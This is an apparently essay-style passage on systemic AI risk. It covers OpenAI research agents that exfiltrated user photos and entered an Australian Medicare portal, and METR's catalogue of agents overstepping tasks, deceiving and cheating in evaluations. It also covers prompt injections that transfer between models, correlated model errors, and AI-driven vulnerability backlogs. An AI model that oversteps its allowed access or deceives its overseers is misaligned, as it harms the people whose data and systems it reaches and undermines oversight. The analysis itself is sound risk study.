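The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* that AI agents in OpenAI's research environment had copied 53 pictures to outside image-hosting sites. People had uploaded the pictures to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had included them in its training process. The sites didn't list the pictures, but anyone with the direct link could open them. OpenAI said this happened without its knowledge or permission, and it got most of the pictures taken down. It couldn't warn the people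 affected because it had already removed the information linking the pictures to their accounts.

The agents could upload the images only because they had both access to them and a way to send files out, which are two of the three elements in Willison's "lethal trifecta". The third element, text from an outsider, matters only when somebody is trying to steal the data. Under least privilege, the agents would have worked on images that belonged to nobody, or on a network that connected only to approved addresses. Either limit would have kept the users' images private, whatever the agents' reason for uploading them.

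Deleting data calls for a different limit. Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant to clear out duplicate patient records, and it is right about 99% of 2,000 apparent duplicates. It would still delete 20 records that aren't duplicates. If the assistant can only mark records for deletion, and ordinary code keeps them for a month first, the clinic can restore all 20 during that month, even though the assistant makes just as many mistakes.

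The Medicare case is harder, because the agent needed the internet to do its job. A list of approved websites would probably have included the portal, since it was the right place to look for the answer. The limit would have to apply to what the agent does on a site. For example, ordinary code could pause the run and call in a person after a site denies access. But sites often deny access for harmless reasons, such as a subscription requirement or an expired link, so reviewers would see many false alarms. After the incident, OpenAI added network restrictions and monitoring.

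The portal also had a weakness that a human intruder could have used. The government had called it outdated, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

### Who is responsible

Computer-crime laws were written with human intruders in mind. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offense to cause unauthorized access to restricted data, but prosecutors must prove that a person intended to cause it. That is difficult when a model acts outside its instructions. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agent to enter the portal, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a person.

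Albanese set up a task force to review the incident and gaps in the law, and said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Government sources told the broadcaster ABC early on that they thought a breach of Australian law was unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. In November the police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, so no court has tested the question of intent. When asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

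Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should consider enforcing existing intrusion laws before writing new ones. Those laws are difficult to apply because they require intent, but a company's claim that it did not intend a break-in gets weaker with each incident. A company that keeps running agents in the same way after learning that they break into other people's systems is knowingly taking a risk. Whether OpenAI did so in the Medicare case depends on what its staff knew by June 18, a month before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

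The government chose to change the law and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new "failure to prevent" offense. This would apply when a company is responsible for developing a model that does harm and hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded." Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone wanted the intrusion. They would instead argue about precautions, such as whether OpenAI should have restricted an experimental model's internet access and monitored what it did online.

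The proposed wording fits OpenAI, which both built and ran the model, better than it fits the clinic. If the clinic gives its assistant permission to delete records that it never needed to delete, the developer of the underlying model may be on trial for its customer's choice. Any strict liability also gives companies a reason not to search their own records, because the search produces the evidence against them. The government's plan therefore includes a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't report incidents quickly. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese cited national security as the reason.

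### Why incident counts give no rate

By mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, picked 18 of the cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 in reports by Anthropic and three in reports by OpenAI. This imbalance mostly reflects what each company had published by then, so it is not a reliable measure of how often their agents misbehave.

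In none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its records, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a catalog of known incidents will contain few in which an agent concealed its actions well, because those would mostly go undiscovered. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

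More incidents come to light when companies or outsiders look for them. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* notes that Anthropic found comparable incidents of its own only after OpenAI's first disclosure, when it manually audited more than 140,000 evaluation runs. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, and it was still working back through 50 petabytes of records month by month. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). The research lab Transluce also identified attempted breaches that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026).

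These numbers don't give a reliable rate. Dividing them gives one organization for every 20 million runs, but the review is unfinished, and many runs may have visited the same organization. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI also sends notices when it is unclear whether its models saw anything private, so some of the 100 organizations may have suffered no breach. Many of the two billion runs may have had no internet access and so could not have reached anybody. Leaving them out would raise the rate, perhaps by a lot. A useful figure would need the number of runs in which an agent could have reached an outside system, and a search of those runs by the same method at every company.

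## Shared models and failures that happen together

Even a reliable incident rate would not show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to approve payments, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so it effectively never happens. If all ten use the same model and a fault in that model causes every failure, they fail together on 1% of days, or three or four days a year.

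The expected number of bank failures is 0.1 a day (10 × 1%), whether the banks use separate systems or share one. At least one bank fails on about 9.6% of days with separate systems, compared with 1% when they share. But when only some banks are down, their customers can often pay from an account at another bank, which is impossible when every bank fails at once. If the harm grows with the square of the number of banks that fail, the average daily harm is 0.109 units with separate systems and 1 unit with a shared one, about nine times as much.

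Even a small shared component can make failures happen together. Suppose ten banks each have their own system that fails on 0.9% of days, and all of them use a component that fails on 0.1% of days. Each bank still fails on about 1% of days, but all ten now fail together about once every three years. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares this to investing. Owning shares in many companies protects an investor against bad luck at one of them, but not against a market crash. Similarly, faults in separate models average out, but a fault in a shared model doesn't. The paper's numbers are illustrative and do not describe real banks.

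When many organizations rely on the same or very similar systems, researchers call it a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. A monoculture can form without anyone making a bad decision. If each bank picks the model that does best in its own tests, they may all pick the same one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a single firm can't see this shared dependence from its own position or remove it with its own controls.

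### When the better tool gives worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also do harm without a fault or an attacker. In its model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest remaining applicant on its list. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same list.

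In an invented example of what can go wrong, one of many applicants is outstanding. Each firm's evaluator ranks that person first half the time, independently of the other rankings. The algorithm ranks them first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that hires first gets the outstanding applicant 50% of the time. When it misses, the other firm has another 50% chance, which adds 25 percentage points, so one of them hires the applicant 75% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the first firm succeeds 60% of the time, but the second has to take the next name on the same list, which adds only 12 points, for a total of 72%.

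Each firm would still choose the algorithm. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, averaged over going first and going second.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 35% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 36% |

Each firm has a better chance with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 37.5% to 36%.

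Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt and that would leave them worse off on average, however accurate their own evaluators are. The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors but not all, and in one such model sharing makes no difference. Sharing also does harm only if the algorithm is just moderately better than the evaluators. If it ranked the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time in the example, the total would be 82%, and sharing would help.

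The losses in these models are usually small. The example's loss is 4%, about the same as in one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out. In a case with three firms, they found a loss of only about 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

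A shared algorithm could also combine the information that separate firms would have used. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates. An algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people, firms using separate estimates did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. But someone has to pay to collect all that information in one place.

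### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different companies should protect the banks if the companies' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

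In the first collection, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. In the second, most questions had ten options and the chance rate was 12.7%, but the models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

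That baseline underestimates chance agreement, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If most people who miss a question choose the same wrong answer, two unrelated models probably will too. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer ten sets of questions five times each, and set the chance level for each pair by how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers.

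Agreement between models stayed above chance, at 0.17 for the pairs whose writing shared the most patterns and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing shared the fewest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou measured shared patterns by how much smaller two models' texts became when compressed together instead of separately. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers made almost no difference to agreement. A buyer could therefore choose a backup model that writes differently from its main one, though even the most different pairs shared some mistakes.

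Other studies measure the correlation between models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models always err together. From this correlation, r, one can estimate how many independent models a group of n is worth:

independent models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.56 raises that to about 4.8%.

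Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation among the leading models, since adjusting for it left the correlation almost unchanged on the main dataset. But the adjustment measured difficulty by how weaker models did, so it could miss questions that are hard only for strong ones.

Similar calculations are possible for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested three companies' models on forecasting events. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found much less overlap between the two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, but it used only 62 questions.

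| Source | Models | Error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges made from five open models | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 of 30 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
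| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude, Gemini | 0.12 | 1.8 of 2 |

The tasks differ too much for a close comparison between rows. People's errors correlate too, at about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, so a crowd of people also gives less information than the same number of independent people would. In the last study, eight weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average, contrary to Kim and colleagues' finding that the most accurate models are the most alike. The overlap depends on the task, so a bank would have to measure it on its own work.

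Correlation also matters less when the models are very accurate. On Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, while a more varied group of eleven, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, was right 91.5% of the time. On a second dataset the varied group did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. A vote can also be less accurate than the best single model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

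Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used various language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan add that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. In a fuller simulation by Kim and colleagues, where each firm filled one job, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models.

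Overlap is more worrying when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write, defend and test a program, they tend to miss the same flaws. That may be too pessimistic, since in the ETH Zurich experiment, coding agents reviewing their own flawed C and C++ programs spotted about 70% of the flaws. But the flaws they missed are the ones most likely to get past a second, similar reviewer.

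### Attacks that work on several models

Attackers also benefit from weaknesses that models share, such as the 104 package names that five coding models all invented. Prompt injections, like altered photographs, can carry over from one model to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition whose organizers tried the attacks written for each model on all the others. Many worked, which, according to the paper, suggests that the models share vulnerabilities and could fail together.

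Attacks carry over more easily from more resistant models to less resistant ones than the other way around. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), the injections that hijacked GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, including 90% of the time for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many injections that worked on less resistant models failed on GPT-5. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model and expect it to work on most others.

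These transfer rates also need a baseline. If a weak model falls for 80% of all injections, a transfer rate of 82.5% is little evidence that it shares a special weakness with GPT-5. Either way, someone who spends a month on an injection that works against one clinic's assistant can reuse it against every clinic that uses the same model, and probably against some that use another.

### How small faults combine

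Systems that differ from one another can still fail together. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), the sociologist Charles Perrow recalls studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, work that led to his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argues that two properties together make some accidents unavoidable. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't work out in time. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

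Suppose the clinic's AI assistant misreads an email and cancels a patient's appointment. The pharmacy's agent takes this to mean that the treatment has ended and stops the prescription, and the insurer's agent then closes the claim. Each agent responded reasonably to what it received. If all this takes four seconds, the patient finds out at the pharmacy counter, but if the pharmacy's agent has to wait a day for a person to confirm before stopping the prescription, somebody will probably notice the first mistake.

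Perrow recommends building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread. Where that's impossible and a failure could be catastrophic, he thinks people should abandon the system. Other researchers have studied organizations such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which avoid catastrophes despite being complex and tightly coupled. Their record suggests that training and discipline can prevent accidents that Perrow considers unavoidable.

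The "flash crash" on the US stock market on May 6, 2010, is a well-documented test of the theory. The asset manager Waddell & Reed wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, which are bets on the future level of the stock market. *The Telltale Trade* (Daly) reports that the firm used a simple algorithm that sold faster when others traded more. *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* (Posner) reports that such a sale would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes because the algorithm ignored price and time.

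The market was already nervous about European debt before the flash crash of May 6, 2010. CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among those who absorbed the first sales. An algorithm that follows trading volume speeds up when other programs trade more, even if they are only passing on the contracts it has just sold them. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below where it had started the day. About 8,000 equities fell 5% to 15%, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which quotes the regulators' conclusion that interacting programs "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets."

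The crash involved algorithmic trading rather than machine learning, so it is evidence about automated systems that react to each other, not about trained models in particular. It fits Perrow's account of complexity and coupling well, but it fits his definition of a normal accident less well. He reserves that term for cases where everyone tried hard to be safe, and running a program that sells billions of dollars' worth of contracts at any price doesn't meet that standard. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima for a similar reason. The trading programs were not copies of one another, but that variety alone did not prevent the crash. Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, give people the time that tight coupling takes away. The regulators wanted the futures and stock markets to coordinate their circuit breakers better.

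Shared models could make such a chain reaction stronger. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that most work on monoculture looks at one-off decisions, whereas in a market each agent's trade changes the price that the others see. Suppose a price falls by 1%, and each fund whose model treats a fall as a reason to sell pushes it down by another 0.09% for every 1% it falls. If three of ten funds react this way, each round of selling is 0.27 times as large as the one before, and

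total fall = 1% / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 1.4%

If all ten funds use the same model, the factor is 0.9 and the total fall is 10%. In reality, buyers would probably step in before the fall reached that size, unless they also relied on that model.

### Dependence on a few providers

It is hard to say how exposed banks already are to these problems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and got 28 responses. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently made little use of it in critical functions. The report warned that growing use could make them critically dependent on outside providers. The field changes quickly, so these findings, now more than a year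 old, may be out of date.

Most of the authorities collected data on AI adoption, but only a few asked firms how critical their AI systems were, and few collected data on whether AI was making firms' trades move together. Many of these surveys were voluntary, and authorities used different definitions of AI, so their results would be difficult to combine. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the UK's Financial Policy Committee identified dependence on a few AI suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system, and a parliamentary committee heard evidence that firms already relied too heavily on them.

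*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 80% of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. A flaw that one of them introduced by accident could quickly reach every product built on its model. The risks of many businesses can also change at once when a provider withdraws a popular model, even if nothing is wrong with the model, or when the businesses all install an urgent software fix in the same week.

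Dependence can be hard to spot because the supply chain has several layers. A bank that buys fraud detection from one company and customer service from another may be using the same model for both. The Financial Stability Board notes that some large technology companies now supply both the models and the computing infrastructure they run on. Two different models may then fail at the same time because they run in the same data center.

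### One strong system or many weak ones

The case for sharing is that few organizations can defend a system well on their own. When Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw, for example, it protected every Copilot customer at once. If each customer had run its own assistant, each would have had to find and fix the flaw, and some would still have it. A single system is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to detect when the outcomes come from one algorithm than when they come from dozens.

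Suppose each of the ten banks could build its own system that failed on 5% of days, while a well-run shared system would fail on 0.1% of days.

| | Ten separate systems (5% each) | One shared system (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bank failures per day | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Average harm, if harm grows with the square of the number failing | 0.725 | 0.1 |
| Chance that all ten fail on the same day | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.1% |

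Sharing is much better on the first two measures and worse only on the third, so the choice depends on how bad it would be for all ten banks to fail at once. If customers can wait a day, the shared system is safer. But if a day without any payments would start a panic that closes banks for good, ten separate systems may be safer, even though each is worse than the shared one.

The shared system's failure rate may rise above 0.1%, because a system that ten banks rely on is worth more to an attacker than one that a single bank uses. On the squared measure, sharing remains better until the shared system fails on about 0.7% of days. The failure rate could reach that level even if the provider stays just as careful.

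Separate systems also help people find out what works. Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of this benefit perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If every firm follows one algorithm that always picks the option with the best record, a good option that was unlucky in its first few trials may never get another chance. In their simulations, groups that did not share information identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared everything.

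Separate systems help only if they fail separately, and the measurements of shared errors suggest that ten banks using three leading models would get less protection than they expect. A different kind of backup may protect them better. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, so they would make poor everyday replacements, but a bank needs a backup only when the main system is down. Simple written rules, such as approving payments under $200 to shops the customer has used before, would probably share even fewer mistakes with a language model. The bank would also have to practice using its backup, since staff who have not run a day's payments on it for five years may not be able to when all ten banks need theirs.

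## Flaws found faster than they are repaired

People who look for flaws in order to repair them can make others less safe for a while. Suppose a volunteer finds a flaw in the free software behind the clinic's booking website that exposes patients' records. The volunteer tells the programmers who maintain the software, and they publish a corrected version, or *patch*. Anyone can now compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. A clinic that installs the patch the same day is safer than before, but one that takes six weeks may be more exposed during that time than it was before the discovery. Until then, perhaps nobody knew of the flaw.

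### Knowledge that helps both sides

Knowledge or tools have *dual use* when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much of the debate about dual use began in biology. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before being carried out or published in full, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a microbe easier to spread. Researchers may have good medical reasons for such work, but the results could also help someone build a weapon.

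Computer security researchers are usually more open. They tell a program's maker about a flaw, allow time for a patch and then publish the details. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing like this helps defenders more than attackers.

Publishing a flaw does little for attackers who would have found it anyway or who couldn't exploit it. It helps attackers who can exploit the flaw but couldn't have found it themselves. Defenders gain more when they didn't already know about the problem, when publication leads more people to work on it, and when a solution exists that they can easily get to everyone.

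Software does well by these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Software flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well know about them already. Biology often does worse. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example, and learning how to make a dangerous virus may not show anyone how to protect people from it.

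Ordinary objects can have the same problem. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much misuse of AI would be harder to fix than software flaws, as flaws in locks are, because it exploits people's habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

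Flaws that AI finds in ordinary programs should be easier to deal with, since programmers can patch them. But that advantage depends on how quickly people write and install patches. If AI speeds up only the search for flaws, more known flaws will remain unrepaired, as with the locks.

### When both sides search harder

The *offense-defense balance* is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given what each side spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to this balance when both sides spend more. One of their models concerns *zero days*, flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two search independently, each flaw the attacker finds has a D/N chance of being one that the defender has found too, so

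expected zero days = A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, because two small random samples of flaws rarely overlap. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has found most of what the attacker finds, and further searching helps the defender.

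The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, that continued effort finds flaws at a constant rate, and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested several changes to these assumptions, and the basic pattern held. The defender benefits when both sides find more of the same flaws, and they thought that automated tools might overlap more than human searchers do. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they would tend to miss the same flaws, which makes a second AI reviewer less useful, but they would also tend to find the same ones.

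The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that defensive searching achieves little, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaws as a defender. The model supports his conclusion when there is little searching, since a defender who finds and repairs one flaw in 100 reduces the attacker's expected supply by only 1%. A 2017 RAND Corporation study supported Rescorla's claim about overlap, though not conclusively, and AI tools may have changed the amount of overlap since.

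The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, which is true only if somebody repairs it. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws but the defender repairs only 20. The attacker can then use 50 × (1 − 20/100) = 40 flaws instead of 25. If details of the other 30 flaws the defender found leak, the attacker gains about 15 that they had missed and can use about 55.

More searching doesn't solve this. If both sides find all 100 flaws but the defender can repair only 20, the attacker can use the other 80, compared with zero in the original model. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run if their tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Defenders would also have to repair flaws that quickly, while coding models add new ones.

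### The backlog

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities entered the public record between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

A separate count shows a similar jump. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) counts the security advisories reviewed by staff at GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitHub published 10,492 of these between January and September 23, 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three full years. No single project explains the rise, since the project with the most advisories accounted for 629. These numbers measure reported flaws, many of which will have existed for years.

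Repairs are harder to count, but the available figures suggest that they lag far behind. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives large organizations early use of its models to find flaws in important software. The project found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

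The ledger marked only about 4% of these flaws as fixed. The true share is probably higher, because some reports were recent and maintainers may fix flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, a model can examine code around the clock, while the maintainer of a free program may be a volunteer with one evening a week to check reports, write patches and make sure they break nothing else.

If a group of projects receives reports of 500 flaws a month and repairs 200, its backlog grows by 300 a month and reaches 3,600 after a year. If the reports then stopped, clearing the backlog at the same rate would take another 18 months.

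Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. If the same share applied to the backlog, they would use about 50 of the 3,600 flaws. The table compares two ways to reduce that number.

| Policy | Unrepaired after a year | Of these, expected to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Repair 200 a month, chosen at random | 3,600 | about 50 |
| Repair 400 a month, chosen at random | 1,200 | about 17 |
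| Repair 200 a month, catching 90% of those that attackers would use | 3,600 | about 8 |

Over the year the projects receive 6,000 reports, of which attackers would use about 84. A team that can recognize 90% of those in advance does better than a team that works twice as fast without prioritizing. But recognizing them in advance is difficult, partly because attackers also choose among the flaws that remain.

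### What the steady share means

VulnCheck found that the exploited share of recorded flaws stayed near 1.4% while their number more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also grew. At that share, the 2025 total of fewer than 50,000 flaws would include fewer than 700 that attackers used, and a total of 100,000 would include about 1,400.

The share should have fallen if AI were finding mostly trivial flaws that attackers ignore, and risen a great deal if attackers were using nearly everything AI uncovers. It stayed steady, which counts against both possibilities. However, the average flaw could also have become less useful while attackers became quicker to use the good ones, so that the two changes canceled out.

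The figure is only a rough guide. Attackers have had ten months to use a flaw recorded in January and only a few weeks to use one recorded in October, so this year's share will probably rise. The figure also includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and it treats a flaw used against one company the same as one used against 10,000.

The number of attacks can therefore rise much faster than the number of exploited flaws. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in early December that there had been more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. His remark is weak evidence of an increase because he gave no figures and didn't define an attack, but it is consistent with a steady 1.4%.

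The share may not apply to a backlog either. It could be higher for unrepaired flaws because attackers can keep using them, or lower if maintainers repair the most dangerous flaws first. The estimate of 50 exploited flaws could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Patches that cause outages

Installing patches faster gives attackers less time, but it can also cause failures. Suppose one patch in 500 causes an outage at the clinic. With 10 patches a month, the clinic has an outage about once every four years. With 50 a month, it has 1.2 a year. If its staff skip some testing to keep up, and one patch in 200 now causes an outage, it has three a year. When other systems depend closely on the one that fails, the outage can spread before anyone can undo the patch.

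A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story on KSL, gives the dates. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on November 11. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had trouble on November 16, followed by Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency on November 17.

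Officials ruled out the most alarming explanations. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that malicious actors had caused them, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, an anonymous source told the Associated Press, but that was a separate incident.)

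The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to AI. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and on October 21 the NSA urged organizations to install the patches. On November 17, an internal network that the agency uses for classified messages went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart properly, including at the NSA. His remarks appear in HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and NSA*, a copy of another version of the Associated Press story.

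The NSA (2026) mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since agencies often install patches during scheduled maintenance. If Clayton was right, AI-assisted research meant to protect the public contributed to an outage at the agency that had passed on the warning, without any attacker's involvement. But this is one official's explanation of one outage, and the evidence doesn't support blaming AI for the whole series of outages.

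### A weakness in everyone's encryption

A weakness in cryptography can be much harder to remove than a flaw in one program, because many programs and devices rely on the same mathematics.

Most of today's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the example of multiplying two very large prime numbers. A computer can do this almost instantly, but recovering the primes from the result would take impractically long. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty, and elliptic curve cryptography depends on a different problem of the same kind. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency NIST finalized three *post-quantum* standards in 2024, which use mathematics that such a machine should not be able to reverse.

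On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement on its website, OpenAI describes the weaknesses as mathematical and as having "always existed". The companies had reported them to the US government but did not publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

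The discovery left the clinic more exposed, although nobody had attacked anything and the clinic's computers ran the same programs as before. A few people now knew of a weakness in some widely used encryption, and everyone else knew there was one to look for. Upgrading can't fully remove the risk, because an eavesdropper may have recorded the clinic's encrypted messages years ago, and new encryption protects only messages sent from now on.

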